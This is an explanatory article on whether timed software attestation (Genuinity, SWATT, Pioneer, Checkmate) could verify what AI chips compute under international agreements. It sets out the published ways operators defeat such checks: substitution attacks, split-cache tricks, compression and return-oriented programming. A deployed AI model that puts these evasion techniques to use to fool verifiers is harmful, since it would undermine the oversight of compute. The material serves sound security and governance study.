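# Can computation time and resource limits verify what an AI workload is really doing?

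## What a timing check tries to establish

Software attestation checks what an untrusted computer is running by giving it a calculation and timing the reply. The prover is the party whose machine is being tested, and the verifier is the party running the test. The verifier first sends a challenge, an unpredictable value that stops the prover from preparing answers in advance. The prover's machine combines the challenge with the contents of its memory and returns a short result. The verifier knows what the memory should contain, so it computes the expected result independently and accepts the reply only if it is correct and arrives before a deadline. The method needs no secret key or trusted chip inside the machine.

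Computer scientists developed the idea for small devices and ordinary PCs (Pioneer, from 2005, is a well-known example). Researchers in AI governance now ask whether similar reasoning could help check compliance with an agreement that limits AI training or use. The prover would be the company or state that operates the AI chips, and the verifier might be a regulator or a rival government.

Any scheme for checking a distant machine must meet two requirements, which *Remote Attestation*, a tutorial by Asokan and Paverd, calls authenticity and freshness. Authenticity means that the evidence reflects the machine's real state, and freshness means that it reflects the current state. The challenge ensures freshness. Authenticity is harder to establish, because a correct answer shows only that the prover had access to the right data. A machine running altered software can still answer correctly if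 it keeps a clean copy of the original and does extra work to consult it. The extra work takes time, and the deadline is meant to detect that delay.

### A worked example

Suppose that an honest machine needs 100 milliseconds (ms) to compute its answer, and that the fastest program that gives the same answer while hiding something needs 135 ms. All timings in this example are invented. The verifier can measure the fixed part of the network delay and subtract it, but an unpredictable part remains, which adds 0 to 10 ms on a good connection. Honest answers then arrive after 100 to 110 ms and dishonest ones after 135 to 145 ms, so a deadline of 120 ms accepts every honest answer and rejects every dishonest one.

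On a worse connection, the unpredictable delay ranges from 0 to 50 ms. Honest answers now arrive after 100 to 150 ms and dishonest ones after 135 to 185 ms, so the ranges overlap. A deadline of 150 ms accepts every honest answer, but it also accepts a dishonest one whenever the unpredictable delay is 15 ms or less, which happens three times in ten if all delays are equally likely. A deadline just under 135 ms rejects every dishonest answer, but it also rejects three in ten honest ones.

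In symbols, let *h* be the honest time, *d* the fastest dishonest time and *v* the largest network variation. A deadline *D* that makes no mistakes has to satisfy

*h* + *v* ≤ *D* < *d*

and such a deadline exists only if *d* − *h* is greater than *v*. Here the gap is 35 ms, which is enough for a variation of 10 and too little for 50.

Even if the verifier can't improve the network, it can make the task longer by having the machine perform the calculation *n* times in a row, starting each round from the previous result and replying only once, at the end. The time gap between honest and dishonest work then becomes *n* × (*d* − *h*), while the network still adds its variation only once.

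| Network variation | Rounds | Honest reply arrives | Dishonest reply arrives | Error-free deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10 ms | 1 | 100–110 ms | 135–145 ms | from 110 to just under 135 ms |
| up to 50 ms | 1 | 100–150 ms | 135–185 ms | none |
| up to 50 ms | 2 | 200–250 ms | 270–320 ms | from 250 to just under 270 ms |
| up to 50 ms | 10 | 1,000–1,050 ms | 1,350–1,400 ms | from 1,050 to just under 1,350 ms |

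Chaining the rounds matters because a dishonest prover with a steady connection can pass ten separate tests. Suppose each test has a deadline of 150 ms and the prover passes three times in ten. If delays vary independently from test to test, ten separate tests are almost as good as a chain, since the prover passes all ten only about six times in a million. But a prover whose delays stay under 15 ms passes every time. In a chain of ten rounds, the dishonest answer takes 1,350 ms even with no network delay, and the deadline can be as early as 1,050 ms.

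Adding rounds widens the gap in milliseconds but leaves the ratio at 1.35 to 1, so errors that grow with the length of the task grow as fast as the gap does. If honest machines of the same model differed in speed by 35 percent, for example because some ran hotter than others, no number of rounds would distinguish them from cheating ones.

The check depends mostly on the dishonest time of 135 ms. Unlike the honest time, which is measured, this figure is a claim about the best program anybody could write, including ones nobody has written yet. Designers try to support it by making the honest code time-optimal, meaning that nobody can make it run faster on the given hardware. Asokan and Paverd list the difficulty of proving this among the limits of timing-based schemes, and they also note that the verifier must know the exact hardware. In the example, an operator who had secretly installed a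 processor 30 percent faster than declared would cut the dishonest time to about 104 ms, well inside the 120 ms deadline.

Another assumption on their list is that the machine under test does not communicate with anyone else while it works. If it gets the answer from another machine, the verifier is timing the wrong computer and the 135 ms is meaningless. Asokan and Paverd also restrict the method to a direct, authenticated connection between the verifier and the machine, because every further network link adds the kind of variation that made the measurement in the second row of the table unreliable.

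### The chips, and the work they do

The machine relevant to an AI agreement is usually a server with several GPUs. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does thousands of arithmetic operations in parallel, which suits neural networks. Each GPU has its own fast memory. The server also has ordinary memory and disks, which hold more but deliver data to the GPU far more slowly. A model consists largely of its weights, often many billions of numbers, which generally must be in GPU memory for the chip to use them at full speed.

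Training sets a model's weights. The chips run the model on a batch of examples, measure the error, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. A large training run can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, and the GPUs exchange their adjustments as they go. Inference uses the finished model to produce answers. The weights stay fixed, and a single server can often run a copy without communicating with other servers. Training also needs more memory than inference for the same model, because the chips must store intermediate results and pending adjustments as well as the weights.

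Training and inference can be hard to tell apart in practice because both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Developers also train models by having them attempt a task many times and reinforcing the successful attempts, and the chips are doing inference during those attempts. A verifier who knows only that a GPU is busy therefore knows little about what it is computing.

The main alternative to timing is the trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that keeps code and data out of reach of all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Asokan and Paverd describe Intel's version, SGX, in which the processor encrypts the protected memory before it leaves the chip. A remote verifier sends a challenge and receives a signed statement of which code is in the protected area. A delay doesn't weaken the signature as evidence, so the verifier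 doesn't need to time the response.

The verifier must instead trust the manufacturer and the secrecy of the keys inside the chip. That is reasonable between a cloud company and its customers, but less so between rival states, where the operator may have the chip for years and a national laboratory to take it apart. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, says that protected computing in recent chips already allows some forms of verification, but that its confidentiality would probably not hold against every state. Software attestation remains attractive because it doesn't depend on a secret in the prover's chip, although it does depend on a list of assumptions about time.

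### What an agreement might want to check

An AI agreement could forbid training runs above a certain size, allow inference only on models the parties have approved, or cap the total amount of computation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers some facts relevant to such agreements verifiable now or in the near future, including how much computing power a party has and how it divides that power between training and inference.

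Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more cautious about rules for what data centres may compute, which they judge cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would require purpose-built verification devices in data centres, plus a jointly checked data centre that could examine sensitive work without exposing it. They also assume, as a deliberate worst case, that developers will be able to spread one training run over many distant sites with little loss, so small data centres need checking as well as large ones. The experts behind the UN brief disagreed much more widely about hardware-based verification between states. The optimists estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the pessimists thought it impossible. In the meantime,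 it would be valuable to have any check that a verifier could do on chips already in place, using only a calculation and a clock.

In 2026 the subject moved from research papers into politics. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help in building the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. In the text quoted by SmarterX, an AI education company, the signatories ask the US government to support international work on technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,300 people eventually signed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, responded with recommendations, including that the United States use its AI dialogue with China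 to prepare verification measures.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the signatories, went further in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, which he called the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. He also named checking other states' compliance as a challenge for global coordination. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would add a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI, but rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". According to *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay (Parekh, 2026), the law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help improve the next, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own.

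A waiting period of this kind governs what a company does with a particular model, and an evaluator on site can ask the staff and look at the records. Rival governments cannot count on having that access to each other. A timing test would not be enough to verify compliance either, because it might help to establish which program is on a chip but could not reveal what the program's output is for.

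No agreement reported by early December 2026 sets a limit that would need a timing check. The closest US agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI), which executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord the companies should have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

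The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, though Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

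### Three different questions

A correct, timely answer from the machine does not by itself show that the operator is keeping the agreement. That conclusion depends on three separate questions, and evidence that settles one may be worthless for the others.

The worked example addresses the question "Is this code running now?" If its assumptions hold, a reply within the deadline shows that the machine under test computed the answer by running the expected program over the expected memory contents. The result covers only the memory the calculation reads and the second or so the test lasts.

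A timing check can also try to establish that nothing else is running on the machine. An operator can describe a program accurately while running other programs alongside it. If the test occupies a tenth of a GPU's arithmetic units, the operator may be able to use the other nine tenths for something else and still pass. To rule that out, the test must keep the processors so busy, or fill the memory so completely, that any other work would delay the answer or corrupt it. Even then, the verifier learns only about the machine it tested.

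A single passed test can't establish what a machine has run over the past months, because a machine that passes at noon could be running any workload at 12:05. The literature calls this the TOCTOU problem, short for "time of check to time of use"; a plainer name is the check-to-use gap. A hypothetical one-second test every hour would observe the machine for less than 0.03 percent of the time. More frequent tests narrow the gap but leave the chips less time for their owner's work.

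Each possible agreement depends on these questions differently. A rule that permits inference on approved models requires answers to only the first two, repeatedly, on every chip it covers. A ban on large training runs depends mostly on the third, because a large run is spread over thousands of chips and many weeks, and one second on one GPU looks much the same whether or not it is part of such a run. A cap on total computation concerns only past work, so the verifier needs a record of the whole period and a way to compare the work the operator has declared with all the work the chips could have done, including work on any chips the operator has not declared.

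## How a timed checksum verifies code on one processor

A checksum is a short value that depends on every part of a larger body of data, so changing a single byte almost always changes it. A prover could cheat by running something else while computing the checksum over a clean copy of the approved program. Between 2003 and 2005, two research groups published three designs meant to make this cheating too slow. Genuinity tested ordinary PCs, SWATT tested the simple processors built into other devices, and Pioneer adapted SWATT's method to PCs.

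### Genuinity

In *Establishing the Genuinity of Remote Computer Systems*, Kennell and Jamieson (2003) imagine an administrator who must decide remotely whether to let several hundred borrowed computers use a file server. The administrator needs to know that each machine runs exactly the expected kernel, the core of the operating system. Each machine must also be a real computer and not a simulator, a program that imitates a processor closely enough to run the kernel, because whoever controls a simulator can read and alter everything the kernel does.

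Simulators are slower than the processors they imitate, and Genuinity slows them further by including the processor's own bookkeeping in the checksum. Some of this bookkeeping concerns the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, and some concerns address translation. The processor converts the virtual addresses that programs use into physical ones, a page (here 4 kilobytes) at a time, and keeps recent conversions in a table called the translation lookaside buffer, or TLB. When the table lacks a conversion, the processor counts a miss, looks the conversion up in memory and discards an older entry to make room. The processor's circuits do all this alongside the calculation, whereas a simulator has to do it in software.

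In its simplest form, the checksum repeats two steps:

*sum* ← *sum* + the value at the next address

*sum* ← *sum* XOR the number of TLB misses so far

XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The steps alternate between addition and XOR, so a prover cannot compute the memory and bookkeeping parts separately and combine them at the end. The addresses follow a pseudo-random order, which looks random but can be reproduced by anyone with the same starting value. If the test read memory from start to finish, each page would cause one TLB miss on first use, and a prover could predict the count without imitating the TLB.

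The test that Kennell and Jamieson measured was more elaborate, with 22 short pieces of code that jumped from one to another. Sixteen read memory, five added the state of the TLBs and caches and the counts of instructions and branches to the checksum, and one collected small timing irregularities to make a random number. The verifier also spread about 2 megabytes of kernel over 16 megabytes of virtual addresses, so that a typical page appeared at about three addresses and the page holding the test code appeared at 2,661. The processor therefore needed far more address conversions than its TLB could hold.

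*An analysis of proposed attacks against genuinity tests* (Kennell and Jamieson, 2004) explains how the test includes the state of the cache in its checksum. The running checksum selects a cache line, and the test mixes in that line's address label and a bit recording which of two neighbouring lines is newer. Both depend on which instructions have run and from which addresses, so altered test code is likely to change the values it has to reproduce.

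The machine first requests a test and reports its processor type. The verifier sends a memory map, which the machine installs. The verifier then sends the signed test code with a public key and starts its clock. The machine turns off interrupts (signals that make a processor drop its current task), runs the code and jumps directly to a part of the kernel that the checksum has covered. That part encrypts the result along with the machine's random number and returns both.

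The verifier stops the clock and compares the result with an answer computed beforehand, preferably on another machine it already knows to be genuine. If the reply is correct and on time, the verifier concludes that a real processor of the stated type is running the expected kernel. The machine then sends an encryption key with the same random number, which ties later messages to the machine that passed. After that, the machine must stay in regular contact. If contact stops for long enough that someone could have paused the machine and read its memory, the verifier must repeat the test.

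To set a deadline, Kennell and Jamieson chose a hard case, a slow 133 MHz Pentium that a much faster machine might imitate. The genuine Pentium answered in 7.93 seconds. On a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4, whose clock ran 18 times faster, an ordinary simulator, Bochs, took 18.53 seconds even though it skipped the instructions that inspect the processor's bookkeeping. The researchers then wrote an idealised simulator, translating each of the 22 pieces by hand in advance. It took 10.72 seconds, which they used as the deadline.

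In the notation of the earlier worked example, *h* is 7.93 seconds and *d* is 10.72 seconds, which leaves 2.79 seconds, or 35 percent of the honest time, for network delays. The estimate of *d* was cautious in that it left out the time a real cheat would need to analyse test code it had never seen. But it was the best time for only one way of cheating, imitating the whole processor. A prover with a genuine Pentium could instead try a substitution attack, which runs slightly altered checksum code that still returns the right value. Shankar, Chew and Tygar (2004), in *Side effects are not sufficient to authenticate software*, reported such an attack that fitted within the 35 percent, though Kennell and Jamieson disputed it.

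Kennell and Jamieson acknowledge that simulators get faster as new computers do, so the test has to fail any processor slow enough for a simulator to imitate within the deadline, even if the processor is genuine.

### SWATT

Simple embedded processors rarely have the counters and cache registers that Genuinity reads. SWATT, published in 2004 by Arvind Seshadri, Adrian Perrig, Leendert van Doorn and Pradeep Khosla, relies instead on the order in which the test reads memory.

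The verifier sends a challenge, which the device uses as the starting value for a pseudo-random sequence of addresses. The device reads the memory at each address, updates a running checksum and returns the final value. If the correct value arrives on time, the verifier concludes that the device's program memory holds the expected contents.

Suppose the prover has replaced part of the program and kept the original bytes somewhere the test does not read. Whenever the sequence reaches a replaced location, the prover has to fetch the original byte instead. It doesn't know in advance when that will happen, so it has to check every address against the altered region before reading. In a hypothetical case where an honest read takes 20 clock cycles and the check adds 2, the dishonest run takes 10 percent longer, whether the prover has changed one byte or a thousand.

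A random walk often rereads locations it has already visited. With *n* locations, the probability that a single read misses a particular location is 1 − 1/*n*, and the probability that *k* reads all miss it is about *e* to the power −*k*/*n*. After *n* ln *n* reads (ln is the natural logarithm), that probability is about 1/*n*, so on average one location in the whole memory remains unread.

For a memory of 1,000 locations, *n* ln *n* is about 6,900. On average, 1,000 reads miss about 368 locations and 6,900 reads miss about one. Doubling the number of reads to 13,800 reduces the chance of missing at least one location to about one in a thousand. In general, after *c* × *n* ln *n* reads, the chance of missing at least one location is at most *n* to the power 1 − *c*, a result from the coupon collector's problem. The number of reads needed per location grows slowly with the size of the memory.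 Missing only about one location on average takes about 7 reads per location for a memory of 1,000 locations and about 14 for a memory of a million, or 14 million reads in total.

Each address and each checksum value also depends on the previous one. Without this dependence, several devices could each compute part of the answer and finish within the time limit (Ankergård, Dushku and Dragoni, 2021, *State-of-the-Art Software-Based Remote Attestation*). They consider the strict limit a drawback, partly because network delays are unpredictable and partly because someone has to keep checking whether a faster version of the code has become possible.

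Designers are still looking for ways to increase the delay that hiding code causes. *TrustCheckpoints* (2025) describes a test that repeatedly reads all of a device's fast on-chip memory, so a prover hiding code there must keep swapping it out to much slower storage.

### Pioneer

A PC has far more memory than a sensor, and much of it changes constantly, so the verifier can't know what all of it should contain. *Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) applies the timed checksum to one small program, the verification function, which then checks and starts another program. The verification function consists of the checksum code, a hash function and a routine that sends results. The exchange between the verifier and the PC has seven steps.

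1. The verifier notes the time and sends a random challenge.
2. The checksum code computes a checksum over the whole verification function, including its own instructions.
3. The sending routine returns the checksum. The verifier rejects a late reply and compares a punctual one with its own calculation.
4. The hash function computes a fingerprint of the program that the verifier wants to run, using the same challenge.
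5. The sending routine returns the fingerprint, which the verifier compares with that of its own copy.
6. The hash function hands control of the processor to the program.
7. The program runs and may send back a result.

Only the second and third steps need a deadline. Once the verifier has accepted the checksum, it can rely on the fingerprint, because the hash function is the expected one, and it can rely on the same unaltered code to start the program. The designers chose not to run the timed checksum directly over the program, because some programs would let a prover save time. For example, a prover could skip reads in a long stretch of zeros.

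The checksum code has to be time-optimal, because a prover with a faster version could use the time saved to hide something. Seshadri and colleagues could not prove that theirs was the fastest possible, but they built it from simple instructions such as addition and XOR, which are hard to speed up, and made each block of code depend on the previous block's result.

The designers also had to keep the processor fully busy. The Pentium 4 Xeon they used can start up to three small operations in each clock cycle, and if the checksum code uses only two of those slots, a prover can put extra instructions in the third without slowing the code. Intel did not publish the details needed to plan the slots exactly, so the designers worked by trial and error. They inserted instructions that do nothing to see whether the code slowed down. In some places it did not, which meant that empty slots remained.

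A calculation is strongly ordered if doing its steps in a different order almost always gives a different result, which keeps the prover from rearranging the work. The numbers 6, 3, 7 and 5 add up to 21 in any order, so two processors could add two numbers each and combine the totals. Pioneer alternates XOR with addition. From left to right, 6 XOR 3 is 5, adding 7 gives 12, and 12 XOR 5 is 9. Two processors could save a step by computing 6 XOR 3 and 7 XOR 5 at the same time, but adding their results, 5 and 2, gives 7 instead of 9.

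The prover could still cheat by computing a correct checksum over a clean copy of the code. To detect this, the checksum includes the values of two registers, which are storage slots inside the processor. The program counter holds the address of the current instruction, and the data pointer holds the address the code is reading. The data pointer is wrong if altered code sits in the proper place and reads a copy elsewhere, and the program counter is wrong if the original sits in the proper place while altered code runs elsewhere. A cheating prover must therefore forge at least one of these values on every pass through the loop, which takes time.

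A prover knows what the program counter should contain, so it could write in the expected number, which is faster than reading the register. To make this harder, Intel's designers divided the loop into four blocks and let the running checksum determine which block comes next, with each jump address entering the checksum. The processor can also redirect reads to a copy without losing any time, but the instructions for doing so are longer. The designers packed the blocks so tightly that longer instructions make the jump addresses wrong, and the prover needs two additional instructions per pass to correct them.

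A correct checksum would be of little use if other software could take over as soon as it finished. The checksum code therefore turns off ordinary interrupts and includes the register that records this setting in its calculation. Some interrupts can't be turned off. When one arrives, the processor automatically saves its state in a region of memory called the stack. Pioneer keeps part of the checksum there, so the interrupt overwrites it and makes the answer wrong. Before the reply goes out, the code also replaces the routines that handle these interrupts with harmless ones. The program started in step 6 inherits these protections as long as it calls no other software.

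### Pioneer's measured margin

On the 2.8 GHz test machine, the cheapest attack that Seshadri and colleagues identified cost the prover an average of 0.6 clock cycles per pass through the loop. The number of passes had to make that tiny cost larger than anything a prover could save elsewhere. The designers assumed the best possible opponent, with no network delay at all and with everything already loaded in the cache. Network delay on their local network stayed below 0.25 milliseconds (ms) and preloading the cache saved 0.0016 ms, so the opponent's advantage was at most 0.2516 ms. The number of passes then has to exceed

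(clock speed × advantage) ÷ cost per pass = (2.8 billion × 0.0002516) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.17 million

The designers doubled the number of passes from 1.25 million to 2.5 million to allow for variation in the network. Over 2.5 million passes, the prover loses about 0.54 ms, and the deadline allowed 0.25 ms beyond the time an honest computation takes.

Seshadri and colleagues tested the scheme from two network locations for two hours each, sending a challenge every two minutes. The verifier caught every dishonest reply and would have caught them even without network delay. At one location it also rejected 5 of 60 honest replies, which the researchers attributed to a poor estimate of the network delay.

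The whole computation took about 49 ms, so the 0.54 ms gap is only about 1 percent of the total, and running more passes would not increase that percentage. The gap was detectable because the checksum code fits in the processor's cache and runs with interrupts off, which kept its running time nearly constant. A clock one or two percent faster than declared would hide the attack.

As a trial, the designers used Pioneer to start a program that checked the Linux kernel every five seconds for rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. The program found the only publicly known rootkit for that version of the kernel. Running in the background, it slowed file decompression by 1.5 percent, a file-system benchmark by 1.9 percent and the copying of a large directory by 3.2 percent. Frequent checks therefore slowed this machine only slightly, but they did not close the check-to-use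 gap. Seshadri and colleagues point out that a malicious kernel could uninstall itself when a challenge arrived, and the detector would find no trace of what that kernel had done before.

### What the three designs assume

All three need the verifier to know the hardware. Pioneer requires the verifier to know the processor's model, clock speed and memory delay. It also assumes that nobody has replaced the processor or tampered with devices such as network cards, some of which can write to memory directly, bypassing the processor. Genuinity can detect the wrong processor model from the processor's bookkeeping, but it has no defence against equipment attached to the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory. Kennell and Jamieson judged that risk acceptable in many settings because such an attack takes considerable skill and equipment. An operator who owns the machines, as in an AI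 agreement, may well have both.

The designs also assume that nobody can write faster code that returns the same answer. *Externally Verifiable Code Execution*, a later summary of Pioneer by its designers, still lists proving that the code is time-optimal and that no mathematical shortcut exists as open problems. Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, proved that a different checksum is optimal in both time and memory, within an abstract model of a computer. They explain that a verifier needs to know the exact minimum time that real code can achieve. A deadline set at a theoretical minimum that no program can reach would reject every honest machine, and a looser deadline leaves open the possibility that a faster program exists.

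Even the fastest checksum code gives no protection if part of the machine is idle during the test. Genuinity and Pioneer both require a single processor, because a second one could alter memory or read secrets while the first computed the checksum. Pioneer also excludes processors that run two streams of instructions at once. Pioneer's checksum code uses all sixteen general-purpose registers, so a prover has no convenient place to keep its own values.

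Another machine, acting as an outside helper, could compute the answer for the one under test. To prevent this, Seshadri and colleagues suggest connecting the verifier to the machine by a direct cable, or configuring the local network so that the machine can reach only the verifier during the test. They therefore recommend Pioneer for networks run by a single administrator, such as a company network or a computing cluster. In an AI data centre, the administrator is the prover, and a suitable helper may be in the same server.

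All three designs also depend on a fresh challenge. Genuinity sends new test code and a new memory map. Pioneer's challenge sets both the initial checksum and the starting point of the pseudo-random sequence, which runs through all 2⁶⁴ possible values before repeating any. Pioneer sends the challenge unencrypted because it only has to be unpredictable, not secret.

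## How the schemes were broken and how their designers replied

A timed checksum's deadline depends on its designers' estimate of the fastest possible cheat, and researchers challenged Genuinity's estimate within a year. Most later attacks instead exploited assumptions about how a processor reads its own memory, how much space is left in a full memory, and what happens after the test.

### The fastest known cheat

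Kennell and Jamieson set Genuinity's deadline by timing a simulator, because they assumed a cheating prover would have to imitate the whole processor. Shankar and colleagues argued that a prover with a genuine processor could cheat while imitating much less of it. The prover can keep the original test code and add a little code of its own to the same page of memory. The processor then produces most of the bookkeeping correctly, and the added code only has to correct the few values that its presence would change.

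Kennell and Jamieson declined repeated requests for their software, so the critics rebuilt the test from the published description and listed the details they had to guess. On a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4, the honest version took 4.71 seconds. The altered version returned the same checksum in 6.38 seconds, which is 35.5 percent longer. Genuinity allowed 35.2 percent, and the difference was smaller than the variation between runs, so the attack finished at about the deadline and left no time for network delay. With a different compiler setting, the critics put the slowdown at 42 percent, which would have been too slow. They pointed out that a prover could make up the difference with a faster processor of the same family, because nothing in the checksum measures time directly, though Genuinity assumes that the prover can't change the hardware.

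Kennell and Jamieson replied that the reconstruction was not a complete Genuinity test. They had written their example for the original Pentium, and later Intel processors lack the instructions it used to inspect the caches. The reconstruction therefore used only counts of TLB misses and branches, and left out the instruction cache, which holds recently run instructions. Kennell and Jamieson argued that on an original Pentium, the added code would have changed the state of that cache. To hide this, they said, a prover would have had to track the correct state, store it somewhere and alter every part of the test that affected it, which would amount to writing a simulator.

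Kennell and Jamieson also objected that 6.38 seconds was only the running time. Every Genuinity test is a new arrangement of code, so a prover would first have to analyse it and work out where to change it while the verifier's clock was running. Future tests could fill the whole page and inspect the caches more often. But they conceded that a test that made its pieces compete too often for the same part of the cache would run so slowly that a faster computer might have time to simulate it.

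Neither side reported running the attack against the full test on a Pentium. The designers based their reply on how the processor works and gave no timings. Outsiders could not check their argument against the code, which its owners had not released. It therefore remains unknown whether the attack would have beaten the original test.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the method would work on newer processors. Shankar and colleagues found that the Pentium 4's instruction counter varied between trials. A verifier must predict every value exactly, so it can use only counters that behave regularly, which are also the easiest for a cheating prover to correct. Kennell and Jamieson answered that a processor has a finite number of internal states and must behave predictably if it starts from a known one. But in their own comparison with a simulator, they had turned off branch prediction,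 the processor feature that predicts which instructions come next, because it was too much trouble to simulate.

Another objection was that the verifier has to do as much computing as the prover to know the right answer, so someone who keeps requesting tests and abandoning them can use up the verifier's supply of tests. Kennell and Jamieson suggested that machines which had already passed could prepare tests for the others, and that machines which failed should wait longer before each new attempt.

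SWATT's designers had found a different fault in Genuinity. They reported that a prover could change the leading binary digit of any number of 32-bit words in memory and still return the right checksum half the time. In a 32-bit sum, such a change affects only the leading digit of the total, and two changes cancel out. The checksum is therefore correct whenever the test reads altered words an even number of times. Kennell and Jamieson replied that their checksum reads single bytes, so a changed digit is added at a lower position in the total and can carry into the digits above it.

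Shankar and colleagues, who had criticized Genuinity, were more favorable to SWATT. They accepted that on a wired device with predictable memory, it gives a very high probability that the memory is intact when the test runs. Five years later, Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) reported a faster attack on SWATT than the one its designers had considered, in *On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices*. They also attacked schemes based on ICE (Indisputable Code Execution), a related timed checksum for wireless sensors. All their attacks ran on commercially available sensors, so they are harder to dismiss than an attack on a reconstruction.

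They argued that the problem would be difficult to fix. Checksum code has to be short and simple so that it runs at full speed, and designers have to write it by hand in the processor's own instructions, where mistakes are easy to make. Adrian Perrig and Leendert van Doorn, two of SWATT's designers, published a rebuttal in 2010, and the attackers replied that their results stood.

### One address, two copies

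Pioneer's checksum includes two addresses, one for the code being run and one for the data being read. These reveal a second copy of the code only if an address always leads to the same contents, but many processors have separate small, fast caches for instructions and data.

Jakobsson (2018), in *Secure Remote Attestation*, describes an attack from Wurster's master's thesis and a related conference paper. The attacker uses its control of the operating system to make the same address return altered code when the processor runs it and the original code when the processor reads it as data. Both addresses in the checksum are then correct. Jakobsson writes that the attack defeated every remote attestation technique existing at the time for processors with separate caches.

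More passes through the checksum loop would not expose this attack, because it adds no time to each pass. Pioneer's code fits in the processor's fastest cache, so the processor can load the altered code before the test begins and run it from there at full speed.

Giffin and colleagues answered with a checksum that rewrites its own instructions as it runs. If the processor is executing a separate copy of the code, these changes reach only the data copy, so the two soon differ and the checksum comes out wrong. Jakobsson was wary of this method, partly because malicious software also uses self-modifying code, and proposed making the checksum much larger. If the honest code exactly fills the second-level cache, which is bigger and slower than the first, a prover that needs room for a second copy must move part of the checksum to main memory. Fetching that part takes at least 500 clock cycles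 on one typical processor, compared with 40 for a miss in the first-level cache. Jakobsson calculated that about 4,000 such fetches would delay a 3.4 GHz processor by half a millisecond, roughly twice the normal variation on a local network.

That proposal makes Pioneer's timing somewhat less steady in order to expose the attack. It also applies only to processors whose second-level cache duplicates the contents of the first-level cache, so the verifier has to know even more about the hardware.

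### Room in a full memory

Some schemes rely less on timing. They fill a device's free memory with random data, which the test also reads, on the assumption that this leaves no room for anything else. Castelluccia and colleagues made room by compressing the approved program, since the random data can't be compressed. They put other code in the freed space and decompressed the program whenever the test read it.

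The amount of space freed depends on the compression method. Vetter and Westhoff (2011), in *Code Attestation with Compressed Instruction Code*, give the figures from the attack. For typical sensor programs, Huffman coding, a simple method, saved 12.19 percent on average, and a more powerful method saved 47.45 percent. With Huffman coding, the routine that expands the program takes up 1,707 bytes, so compressing a 25.9-kilobyte program would leave room for about 1.5 kilobytes of hidden code.

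Expanding the program takes time, and *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, by Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues, reports that the attack's inventors admitted a timing check can detect it. The attack therefore defeats schemes that rely on full memory and set a loose deadline. It is much less effective against schemes like Pioneer, whose deadline allows only a fraction of a millisecond.

Vetter and Westhoff proposed storing the approved program in compressed form, so that a prover could compress it little further. If the honest program is compressed in large blocks, a prover has to use large blocks too, and a test that reads memory in random order forces it to decompress the same blocks repeatedly. For their 25.9-kilobyte program, they calculated that a prover using 2,048-byte blocks would have to read up to 37 megabytes during a single test. That would take up to 40 seconds on a device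 that reads 1 megabyte per second but less than a second at 50 megabytes per second, so faster memory leaves a shorter delay to detect. The device would also need a special processor that can run compressed code. Software attestation was meant to avoid the need for a tamper-resistant chip, and Vetter and Westhoff say the special processor makes sense only if it costs less than such a chip.

### Unaltered code that does something else

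The other generic attack by Castelluccia and colleagues used code that was already on the device. When a program calls a subroutine, it stores the address to return to afterwards in data memory. An attacker who can change those stored addresses can make the processor jump between fragments of the approved program in an order its author never intended. This technique is called return-oriented programming, and with enough fragments it can produce almost any behaviour. A checksum over the program memory is still correct, because the instructions there are unchanged.

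SWATT reads only program memory. To check data memory too, a verifier would have to predict what the data should be at the moment of the test.

Kovah and colleagues, citing Perrig and van Doorn's refutation, write that these schemes are designed mainly to establish code integrity, meaning that the code in memory is the expected code. On that view, a return-oriented attack defeats a property that the schemes were never meant to guarantee. This is a reasonable defence of the checksum, but it narrows what a verifier can conclude from a passed test. Most verifiers want to know what a machine is doing, and intact code is useful to them mainly as evidence of that.

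Kovah and colleagues took the attack seriously because they had asked an outside group to try to break their system, and one member independently came up with a simpler version of the same idea. In response, they made the checksum also cover the return addresses of the functions that had called it. A prover that altered those addresses would then have to forge them on each pass, which takes time. This protects the route into and out of the test but not the return addresses used by the rest of the machine's software.

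### A test over a real network

Kovah and colleagues at MITRE, a US research organisation, wanted to know whether Pioneer's method would work in an ordinary office. In 2012 they reported results from Checkmate, their own version for Windows. It used the standard Windows networking system, whereas Pioneer's designers had built their code into a particular network driver.

They tested it on 31 identical Dell desktops, separated from the verifier by ten network links that included six switches and three routers. Each test made 2.5 million passes and took about 111 milliseconds (ms). To attack it, the researchers wrote the best forgery they could. Windows loads the test code at an address that the verifier can't predict, so the machine has to report the address, and the forgery reported a false one. This saved some work, but the forgery still needed 14 instructions at the end of each pass, compared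 with 5 in the genuine code.

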